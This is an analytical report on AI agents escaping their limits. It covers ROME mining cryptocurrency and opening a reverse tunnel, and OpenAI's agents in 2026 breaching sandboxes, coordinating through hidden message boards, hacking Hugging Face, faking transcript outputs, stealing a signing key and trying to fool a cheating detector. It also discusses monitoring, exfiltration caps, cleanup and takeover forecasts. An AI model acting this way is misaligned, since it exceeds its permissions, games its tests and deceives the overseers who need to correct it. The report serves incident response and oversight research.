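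Bath's cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) writes that the attack on it began on 3 May. Late on 11 May, Balena's administrator received a warning about ARCHER with a vague subject line, and the team started work on it the next afternoon. That evening the administrator proposed blocking outgoing connections, and Davenport approved this three minutes later. On 13 May Davenport discovered that the university's mail system was treating the team's emails about the incident as spam. Later that day, in the afternoon, the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena, and within 47 minutes users had an email telling them it was offline.

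Bath took about ten days to detect the intrusion and less than an hour to decide on a response and stop it. Getting the cluster back into service took another nine days. Even then, the team didn't know which flaw had given the intruders full control, so they couldn't be sure they had fixed it. According to Davenport, people without access to classified information still don't know which flaw it was.

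### What ROME did during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a joint team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a more recent case in which an AI agent started the mining. The agent, ROME, is a language model that the team trained to carry out software tasks. In part of its training, ROME attempted tasks by running commands and reading the results. A program scored each attempt, and the training adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt, or episode, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on network access.

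Early one morning, the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first assumed somebody had misconfigured the limits on outgoing traffic or an outsider had broken in. But the violations kept recurring across several training runs, with no clear pattern in time.

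To find the cause, the team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its own system records and the records of each training episode. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs for those episodes contained the commands that had led to the traffic. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse tunnel (an outgoing connection through which someone outside can send commands back in) from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Neither the task instructions nor the tasks themselves required any of this.

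The match in time and the logged commands are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but why it did so is less certain. The team describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, the score-based method used in training, and says it arose without explicit instruction. But many of the tasks came from public code repositories, and a file in one of them could conceivably have pointed the agent towards mining. The account doesn't reproduce the logs or discuss this possibility. It also doesn't state how many episodes were involved, how long the mining lasted or how much the agent mined.

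ROME is a borderline example of a rogue deployment. The agent stayed inside an approved training run and its commands were still logged, but the intended limits on its network access had failed. Compute accounting would probably have missed the mining, because the GPUs belonged to an approved job.

The team responded by changing the training data. It reviewed the logs across its whole dataset and sorted the problems it found into safety and security, obedience to limits, and trustworthiness. It then built tasks with hidden temptations or attacks, such as a coding task in which changing protected system files looks like a shortcut, and wrote examples of agents completing them safely, which it used in later training. This could make the behaviour less common, but it wouldn't help anyone notice a recurrence. The team doesn't mention changing the firewall or the sandboxes' network limits.

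### Watching the traffic that leaves a cluster

Outgoing traffic exposed both ROME and the NSF researcher. One way to monitor this traffic is to compare it with a baseline, a record of normal traffic. Staff spend several weeks recording how much data each machine sends, when, and to which addresses. Software then raises an alarm when traffic differs too much from the baseline.

Suppose a server sends an average of 20 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 5 gigabytes, and the alarm is set at three standard deviations above the average, or 35 gigabytes. Copying out 1 terabyte of weights in a day would set it off immediately. An intruder who copied 5 gigabytes a day would need 200 days. If the server's normal traffic follows a bell curve, total traffic would cross the threshold on about 2% of those days, setting off four or five alarms in all. Staff could easily mistake each one for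 a busy day. If the software keeps updating its baseline, the baseline will gradually come to include the extra traffic.

A list of approved destinations works better against miners, because they exchange only small messages with the service that sends them puzzles. A training server needs few outside connections, perhaps to a library of software packages and a data supplier, so staff can block everything else. Under such a list, the NSF researcher's foreign connection would have broken a rule on any day of the week. The list is less useful if it includes a site where anyone can upload files, since an intruder can send data there.

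A check at the edge of the network can catch traffic that the software on the servers lets through. Alibaba's sandbox system had network rules for each sandbox, but suspicious traffic still reached the firewall. The check has to cover outgoing connections, because a firewall that blocks only incoming ones doesn't stop a reverse tunnel opened from inside.

Volume limits put a ceiling on how fast anyone can copy the weights out. The calculation is:

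transfer time = file size in bits ÷ transfer rate in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, it takes 1,000 days.

Someone who reads the alert within a few hours can still interrupt the transfer on the slower connection, but on the faster one the transfer may finish before anyone opens the alert, so the limit has to block traffic automatically. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would delay the theft long enough that newer models would probably have replaced the stolen one.

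The cap has to apply to the combined total from all machines. If 100 machines each have their own allowance of 1 gigabyte a day, together they can send the terabyte in ten days. An intruder can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. At a quarter of the original size, the file takes 250 days to send under a combined cap of 1 gigabyte a day.

Strict caps on outgoing data are impractical for machines that serve customers. Ten million 4-kilobyte answers a day add up to 40 gigabytes, and an intruder could try to hide pieces of the weights among them. A company can still apply a tight cap to machines that store weights or run experiments.

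### Watching what accounts spend

When agents rent machines or pay for a hosted model, staff can monitor the spending in much the same way as traffic. They can compare each project's spending with its normal daily amount, list approved suppliers, machine types and regions instead of approved destinations, and set a spending cap instead of a volume limit.

Suppose an accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent and one copy of a model needs eight. Running the copy costs $576 a day. That would be hard to notice in a company account that normally spends $50,000 a day and often varies by $5,000, but it would nearly quadruple the bill for a project that normally spends $200 a day. Companies should therefore set a spending alarm for each project, as well as one for the whole company in case an agent spreads its spending over many accounts.

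Spending alarms can be slow because providers may take hours to update their billing records. They are also poor at catching small deployments, such as the example of ten GPUs for one hour, which would cost $30 at the same price. A cap works faster than an alarm if the provider counts usage as it happens and refuses requests above the limit. Neither helps the developer if the agent pays with an account stolen from someone else, because the alarm then goes to the account's owner.

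A company doesn't get a rental bill for its own machines, but it can charge each project internally for the accelerator-hours it uses. The mining at CSIRO cost roughly A$2,500 a day. If a charge that size had appeared on a research group's statement, somebody would probably have asked about it. Internal charging might also have helped in the NSF case, where the mining used up time allocated to research projects.

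### The false-alarm problem

Most alarms have innocent causes. Suppose monitoring software examines a million events a day, such as logins, new connections and purchases, and wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Staff then receive 1,000 false alerts a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is about 167 hours of work, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people.

If ten of the million events come from a rogue deployment and the software catches all ten, only about 1% of the 1,010 alerts are real. An analyst who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time, so users can learn to ignore even a detector that sounds extremely accurate.

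Staff can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more real events. They can also require two different signals before they act. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of events and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag only one event in a million, which means one false alert a day if there are a million events a day. But if each catches 90% of real events, the pair will catch only 81%. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, since launching a big experiment can increase traffic and spending at the same time.

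Grouping alerts by machine, account and time loses less information. A thousand alerts scattered over a large cluster may be normal, but fifty different ones from the same few servers within ten minutes deserve immediate attention. A burst of severe and varied alerts at Alibaba led the team to meet early in the morning, but its first explanation was wrong. OpenAI's staff also misjudged an alert they had read in June 2026. Reducing false alarms gives people more time to investigate, but they still have to work out what each alert means.

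### From an alert to an owner

Suppose a firewall reports a connection at 03:12 from inside the cluster to an unapproved server abroad. The firewall's record gives an internal address, which staff must trace to a machine. If many machines share the address, staff also need the network's record of which one was using it at that moment. The clocks used for the two records have to agree, because a difference of a minute could lead staff to the wrong machine.

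The scheduler's records then show which jobs were running on that machine at 03:12. If there were none, the work belongs in the residual, and staff should examine the machine's running programs directly. If there were several, staff can compare the jobs with the times of other alerts. If an unrelated job runs a tenth of the time, the chance that it is running during all of five alerts at unrelated times is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Even among 1,000 such jobs, it is unlikely that any would match all five alerts by coincidence.

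Alibaba's team similarly compared the times of alerts with the times of episodes. Its sandbox system can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so a single alert might have matched many episodes. The violations recurred with no clear pattern, which was confusing, but each recurrence gave the team another time to compare. The comparison is less reliable when the alerts all fall at the same hour, because every job that runs nightly at that hour will match.

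The job's records also include the credential used to submit it, which identifies the account. An intruder may have been using that account, as happened in Europe in 2020. Login records can show whether the person connected from an unusual place or at an unusual time. Staff should then phone the account's owner or speak to them in person, because an intruder who controls the account may be able to read its email.

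Next, staff need to find the process that started the suspicious program. Operating systems can record which program launched another, so staff can follow the chain back to a login session, a timer or an agent's command. If they delete only the miner, whatever launched it may start it again. For example, the 2020 miner that ran only at night depended on a timer.

With ROME, the operating system's records alone might have traced the activity only to training software that the team had started itself. The model's logs linked the activity to the agent because they contained the agent's own commands. A developer can make this tracing easier by labelling every command and connection with its episode and agent.

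The last step is to find the person responsible for the work and ask about the specific activity. ROME's developers had approved the training run but hadn't asked for the connection, so asking them only whether the job was theirs would have got a misleading yes. Staff also need to check the answer against a record of what was approved. The NSF researcher readily admitted starting the processes and said they were tests, but they were still unauthorised.

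Staff should act before the trace is complete. They can block the machine's outside connections first, then save a list of its running programs and open connections before cancelling the job, because much of that information disappears when the job ends. Then they should search the rest of the cluster for the same credential, destination and program, and warn other organisations that may be affected. The bitcoin miner was using supercomputers at two universities, so a search of one university's machines would have missed the jobs at the other.

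## OpenAI's agents from May to July 2026: the warnings before the shutdown

Between late May and 19 July 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble with their agents four times, but only the last led to a lasting stop. By then, agents that OpenAI was training and testing had sent one another tens of thousands of messages, reached the internet without permission, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had far longer to work out what was happening than Alibaba's team, which misread its first alert but kept investigating until it found the cause.

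Nearly everything known about what the staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report on 26 August. All times are in UTC.

### How the agents began leaving messages

The agents worked in sandboxes, where OpenAI let them install software from a package store, a server that keeps copies of software for other machines. The store could download packages from the internet, but many of the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Many agents also shared one credential for the store, so an agent could find what others had left there.

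According to OpenAI, the trouble started when agents were given tasks they couldn't complete. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to make the package store fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had made the store send requests to the internet for them, partly by using information in the notes.

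Some of this happened during reinforcement learning, so behaviour that raised an agent's score became more common. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had increased during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. That model also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. Missing the problem in May delayed the response, and the training that followed probably made the behaviour harder to remove.

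### Each signal and what staff did about it

An internal team was the first to notice. Around 26 May, it saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI hasn't explained what the team did next or whom it told.

A month later, agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. On 26 June they used a flaw in the package store to give themselves administrator accounts on it. The next day a security tool flagged something in the research environment scanning the network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were also using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

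Their advice is easier to understand because the run was a hacking test, which produces traffic that looks like hacking, so any alert about it comes with an innocent explanation. But the test didn't explain why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board. Pausing the run would also have done fairly little harm, since staff can run a test again.

Over the following week, agents ran their own programs on the store and used it so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July staff opened a security incident and found an administrator-level break-in. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The leaders seem to have dealt only with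 the faulty server, and not with the agents that would try the same thing on its replacement.

Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight on 8 July, an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt store. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board, and this time they wrote their messages as folder names.

OpenAI describes no internal alert between the restart and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. At 04:38 on 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and by 16:07 they were running commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as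 a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, after agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's own systems, a security tool raised the alert that finally led to the stop. It had flagged unusual use of accounts connected with the package store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In that time, agents took full control of a machine underneath the store and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July, staff connected the company's agents with the break-in at Hugging Face and finished blocking new ExploitGym runs.

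| Date | What staff had noticed | What they did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages on the board and forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described | About 55 |
| 27 June | Network scanning, traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | 23 |
| 4 July | The package store had stopped working | Opened a security incident the next day | 16 |
| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in | Took the store offline and rebuilt it | 15 |
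| 7 July | No new signal | Resumed cyber evaluations | 13 |
| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts | Began stopping the runs that afternoon | 1 |

Most of this delay was the time it took to decide to stop the agents. The alert on 27 June came about a day after the agents had taken over the store, so a faster detector could have shortened the delay by only about a day. The order to stop came 22 days after the alert. A stop on the day of the alert would have come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

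A pause alone wouldn't have been enough, though. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July, and agents were online again within hours of the restart. Staff needed to understand what the agents had been doing before letting them continue.

OpenAI's public account of these warnings has changed. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) didn't mention the earlier signals and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In the technical report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". "Should" is fairer, given what the on-call staff had found on 27 June.

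### The outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' records, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, commands and results.

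The investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. After the first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written about the attack were missing, and a larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by searching for the board's address. This time the investigators found the exact command behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and a likely author for six more.

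METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work separately. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

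Some agents took on the job of coordinating others. One sent hundreds of assignments and had other agents recruit those that had nearly used up their computing budgets for experiments that might ruin the recruits' own test results. Coordination made the group more capable than a single agent with the same model. It also let work continue after an agent's run ended, because the agent could leave its notes to a successor, so stopping one run at a time would not have stopped the project.

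METR also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their work would be checked for cheating, which corrected OpenAI's first explanation that they wanted the test's solutions. In an ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags within hours. But after reading the research paper about the test, they reasoned that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

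Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Before running a test like this, a developer could remove the tasks that nobody can solve or give agents an accepted way to report them. Either step would give agents much less reason to look for a way out.

METR searched the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent tried to. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to join. Developers therefore can't count on agents to report one another, even if some refuse to take part.

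The investigation has serious limits. OpenAI restricted its scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the company had detected and handled the incident, so METR can't confirm the delays calculated above. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, when making judgement calls, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

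There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, and once described an agent's malicious code change without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it". These problems have less effect on the figure of 1,200 agents, which comes from a text search. The figure of 700 attackers depends on the model's judgement of what each agent was doing, and the conclusions about motive depend on that judgement even more.

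### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified records of what an agent did. The agents had broken out of the inner layer of their sandboxes and interfered with the software that ran their commands. On 9 July they could add false text before a command's real output. By the morning of 11 July they could make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, the transcript records the output "SPOOFTEST" for a command that should have printed "REAL".

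All the cases that METR found were small, obvious tests. To set up the trick, an agent had to issue commands that appeared in its transcript, and METR found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries. But the search was least likely to find skilful forgeries, and it missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's account, because the transcripts OpenAI gave METR contained the false outputs. OpenAI may keep another record at a lower level, or it may mean only that agents didn't alter logs after they were stored. Neither organisation explains the difference, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. METR's finding is more specific and comes with examples, so developers should assume that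 an agent can put false results into its transcript.

Transcripts are still useful, but some parts deserve more trust than others. The model writes its own reasoning, while a command's output comes from the machine the agent is working on, and an agent that controls that machine can fake the output. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with records kept elsewhere, just as staff can compare a server's logs with an outside power meter. METR did something similar when it matched transcripts to messages in the package store. A separate network gateway could also record a connection that a transcript left out.

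Those other records also need protection. METR used a copy of the message board from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

In both August documents, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In this monitoring, an AI reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

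There is good reason to believe the claim for this incident, because the agents were remarkably open in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others discussed cheating explicitly. A fairly simple monitor could have flagged such statements, and with 1,200 agents on the board it would have had many chances.

But this estimate was made after the event. OpenAI says that for its review of past runs, it used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at detecting this type of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on a case that had helped to shape it. The company also gives no false-alarm rate, and with tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate could mean many false pages.

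The promised warning could also have come fairly late. After the restart, agents first reached the internet more than three days before the breach, so a page one day before it would have left them online for about two days. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff received an alert two weeks before the breach, investigated it and let the run continue. OpenAI's new rule may therefore matter more than the improved monitor, because it tells responders to pause suspicious activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

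OpenAI's estimate is least useful for predicting how its monitor would perform against agents that are hiding from people. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. METR often found them reasoning about how to get past automated security checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human notice, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code. They didn't disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Agents trying to deceive investigators might keep their plans out of their written reasoning, and the estimate provides no evidence about that case.

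### Whether this was a rogue deployment

OpenAI had started these runs, knew which machines they used and could cancel them. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, including the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The missing filters don't make the runs a rogue deployment, since OpenAI never meant to apply them there.

OpenAI did intend to restrict the agents' internet access and keep them separate from each other, but the agents got around both safeguards. From 8 July, at least some of them were running without safeguards that OpenAI believed were in place. On a literal reading, that makes them a rogue deployment inside an approved job. ROME was a borderline case for the same reason, but OpenAI's agents went much further by gaining administrator access to a cluster and starting programs there that no person had approved.

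Still, the case lacks the features that would make a rogue deployment hardest to stop. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that agents copied any weights or ran a model outside the approved runs. As with ROME, compute accounting would have found nothing, because staff had ordered the tests. For the same reason, once staff decided to stop the models, they could do so by cancelling the test. If a hidden copy had been running under another account, they would have had to find it first.

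### Cotra's forecast

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a Substack post quoted by Platformer that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would begin with a takeover of the AI company. Cotra argued that if agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness increased by as much again, they might try very hard to keep a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside the company. Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027, and thought such a deployment could plausibly spiral into a takeover.

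The six months in the forecast apply only to agents being able to set up the deployment. In Cotra's scenario, a takeover would take longer, with the agents tampering with monitoring and drawing in newer models while the company handed over more of its work to them. Some readers misread the forecast as predicting a takeover within six months and objected that most routes to power, such as robot armies or superhuman persuasion, wouldn't exist by then.

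The evidence for the first step is fairly strong, because OpenAI's agents had already gained administrator access to part of the company's systems and obtained credentials for its security monitoring. The evidence about motive is weaker. These agents were after a test score, and one reader suggested that they were simply trying very hard to complete the task and that communication and concealment were useful for doing so. If so, they would be less likely to maintain a secret deployment after the task ended. That isn't very reassuring, because the agents had kept their project going across many separate runs, and some gave up their own chance of a good score to help the others. There is no scale for measuring the "50%", so it is best read as an expression of alarm.

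Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, doubts a related scenario in which AI speeds up its own development so much that people can no longer monitor it. It suggests that careless AI companies may be the biggest short-term risk, and criticises OpenAI for responding too slowly, with some hacks going unnoticed for weeks. The delays support that criticism, but they also make Cotra's first step more worrying. Even after its agents crashed a server, OpenAI took another two weeks to stop them. A few dozen agents that sent fewer messages and avoided the security tools might have lasted much longer.

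## How OpenAI shut its agents down

OpenAI cleaned up after its agents twice in July 2026. On 5 and 6 July, staff repaired the package store that agents had taken over. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the new store came online. The second clean-up started on 19 July and covered many more systems. Ten days later, staff found one more version of a related model still running.

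### Why the first clean-up failed

On 5 July, responders found that the store had an administrator account no employee had authorised, and storage areas and plug-in programs that agents had added. They took the store offline, kept its contents for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. A new store came online at 01:16 on 6 July. According to OpenAI, staff also stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential, blocked the method agents had used to make themselves administrators, and limited the requests that agents could send.

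These repairs had some effect. At 12:56 that day, three attempts to reach outside websites through the new store failed. The first success came at 00:06 on 8 July, but the 47-hour figure overstates how well the repairs held, because OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations. The earliest transcripts that METR examined from the restarted evaluations begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. If those agents were among the first to start, agents took only about three hours to reach an outside website.

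The new store still had the main features agents had exploited. It could connect to the internet to download packages, and agents could send it requests, so one more flaw was enough to give them a way out. Many agents also still shared the store. Taking away the shared credential didn't stop them from leaving messages there, because an agent could create folders without logging in, as OpenAI acknowledges in its summary.

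OpenAI had also left the model unchanged. Rebuilding the store erased the old messages as a side effect, but agents soon replaced them. METR found that agents started two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and that the founder of the second didn't know about the first. If staff had wiped both, agents would probably have made a third. The unsolved tasks were still in the test, so agents had as much reason as before to look for a way out.

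### What outlasted the agents

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face were gone. METR thinks something outside the agents probably killed them but doesn't know what, and OpenAI hasn't described ordering a stop that day. Most of the group's processes ended, and nobody cleaned up after them.

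On the morning of 13 July, agents that were still running stole the package store's signing key. The store uses this key to mark its access passes as genuine, so anyone who has it can make a new administrator pass. Agents left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for making passes in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found this material, made themselves a pass and became administrators of the store again. They then gained administrator access to the cluster. These agents ran on a different internal model and, according to *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI points out that agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running in the store, because they could make a new pass at any time.

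Ending processes is therefore not enough to eradicate a rogue deployment. Even if every agent from the first group had been gone by 19 July, the second group would still have got in, and deleting the administrator accounts wouldn't have kept them out. Staff had to replace the signing key so that the store would reject every pass made with the old one.

On 9 July, agents had also replaced a trusted piece of software in the store's cache with their own version. Any test machine that started or restarted after that could have fetched the agents' version and run it automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Changes like this are dangerous if they remain in place, because responders routinely restart machines, often to get rid of an intruder.

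The agents' notes also persisted. METR saw a later wave of agents rediscover the message board after 13 July and adopt the first group's method of signing messages to prove who wrote them.

### The second clean-up, step by step

OpenAI gives these steps and dates:

| Date | What staff did | What it took away |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs and disabling the test | The agents that were running |
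| First hours of 20 July | Ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 agent-made administrator accounts | Known footholds and message boards |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, sharply cut the sandboxes' network access and blocked their access to the package store | Ways out |
| From about 20 July | Wiped and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised, and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage | Programs hidden on those systems |
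| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the research model's family stopped, and locked down the weights | The model itself |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it | Remaining uses of the model |
| 29 July | Found one more checkpoint of the same family running and shut it down | The last known copy in use |

The biggest improvement on the first attempt was in how staff restricted network access. In early July, they had blocked the particular flaw that agents had used. On 20 July, they started by blocking all outgoing connections from the sandboxes, and later removed the package store from that environment. Cutting off access to the server also prevented agents from using flaws in it that were still unknown. Staff also stopped anyone from creating new entry points from the internet to these systems, because agents had created some on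 19 July.

Even so, removing the agents' access took longer than stopping their runs. An agent had created an administrator account on the store at 16:48 on 19 July, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they started stopping runs. Until then, any agent they had missed could have used the account. OpenAI's timeline also records that agent-made workloads and disks were deleted at 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping runs, but it doesn't identify who deleted them. If the agents did, they may have removed evidence that responders needed.

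Agents had also left files outside the company, using a stranger's account on another company's storage service to hold stolen credentials and attack programs. In its July updates, OpenAI counted four outside accounts on four services that agents had used in the incident, two of them only to read data. Staff saved copies of the public files on the storage service before having them removed. The files included Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. That match helped OpenAI work out that both companies were investigating the same agents.

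In its report, OpenAI describes the rebuilt machines and deleted accounts in detail but doesn't say whether it replaced all 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July. This is an important gap because a stolen signing key had led to a second break-in.

The last three dates in the table are hard to reconcile. Staff reported that the whole model family's workloads had stopped by 23 July, but OpenAI didn't stop the main model's training and inference until 25 July. The earlier report may have covered fewer kinds of work, or it may have been wrong. The last date, 29 July, is for the extra checkpoint, which OpenAI describes as "low-traffic". Few people or programs were sending it requests, so hardly anyone would have noticed it.

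That checkpoint was probably a version of the model that staff had set up and forgotten, and not, as far as anyone has reported, a rogue deployment. But if OpenAI needed until 29 July to find a checkpoint that nobody was hiding, finding a hidden one could take much longer. Compute accounting should be good at finding checkpoints that are still running, because a loaded model occupies accelerators even when it is handling few requests. Staff could have listed every group of chips serving a model and checked which checkpoint each one held.

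OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the copies that researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. METR couldn't run the main model during its investigation, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers couldn't either.

The shutdown didn't cover GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, which stayed available to customers. OpenAI defends keeping it available by arguing that customers get it with safeguards that were missing from the test. In the company's experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The argument is reasonable for customer use, though the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself.

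### Whether anything escaped or survived

OpenAI's accounts from July and August don't report that model weights left the company, and neither does METR's. The cluster that agents took over supported the sandboxes where agents run commands, and OpenAI doesn't describe it as storing weights. The agents were also looking for information about their test, which they wouldn't have found in the weights.

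However, OpenAI hasn't explicitly ruled out a theft of model weights. It says the incident had no impact on customer data or its products, but it doesn't say the same about weights. It also doesn't report checking how much data left its network in those weeks. One of the larger transfers it describes is a 731-megabyte file that an agent brought in through the package store. A terabyte of weights would be about 1,400 times as large, so a theft of that size should have left a clear trace in the traffic records, if the company kept them.

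It is less clear whether agents left something running inside OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by The Peak, wrote that it was "totally consistent with public evidence" that agents had set up persistent rogue deployments there after 12 July. The Peak took this to mean deployments that people couldn't shut down. That goes further than Patel's words, because a deployment that persists by staying hidden may be easy to stop once somebody finds it.

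Patel's claim is consistent with the public evidence, but that is weak support, and nobody has produced a sign that such a deployment exists. METR's investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so no outside group has published a study of how the agents behaved on 19 July, when their access was greatest. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that day's hacking far more serious than the attack on Hugging Face, which is true in terms of access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster, which would have removed anything hidden there, but not something on a machine that staff never suspected. The company could answer Patel better by publishing how much of its computing from July and August it can match to approved jobs.

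### Why this shutdown was easier than the feared case

The models ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, so its staff could stop them without having to find the weights on someone else's servers or ask another company to turn off its chips. The agents' programs at Hugging Face and elsewhere were only tools that the models operated remotely, so nothing was operating those programs once the models stopped.

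Shutting down the main model was also less disruptive than shutting down a product, because only a small number of OpenAI's staff used it, for research. Stopping GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off paying customers, which would have made the decision much harder for managers. OpenAI did accept greater disruption elsewhere. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and it reported on 26 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

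The agents weren't trying to survive. The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that they weren't really "running amok", and their response to losing access supports this. METR found that when Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, one agent guessed that the service was under maintenance and decided to wait, while another told the board that a credential had stopped working. Some agents had agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs.

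But agents did protect their project by backing up their notes to the message board in case their sandboxes crashed. After several waves of crashes, one agent set up programs that sent regular signals to the board, so that the others would know when a sandbox had gone down. It wanted to understand the crashes because it hoped to use them to fool the test. Agents that wanted to avoid a shutdown could use the same system as an alarm and start copying themselves as soon as the first signals stopped. Responders facing such agents would have to cut the network everywhere before cancelling any job. OpenAI did not need to do this, and stopped the runs first.

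### The 30-minute rule

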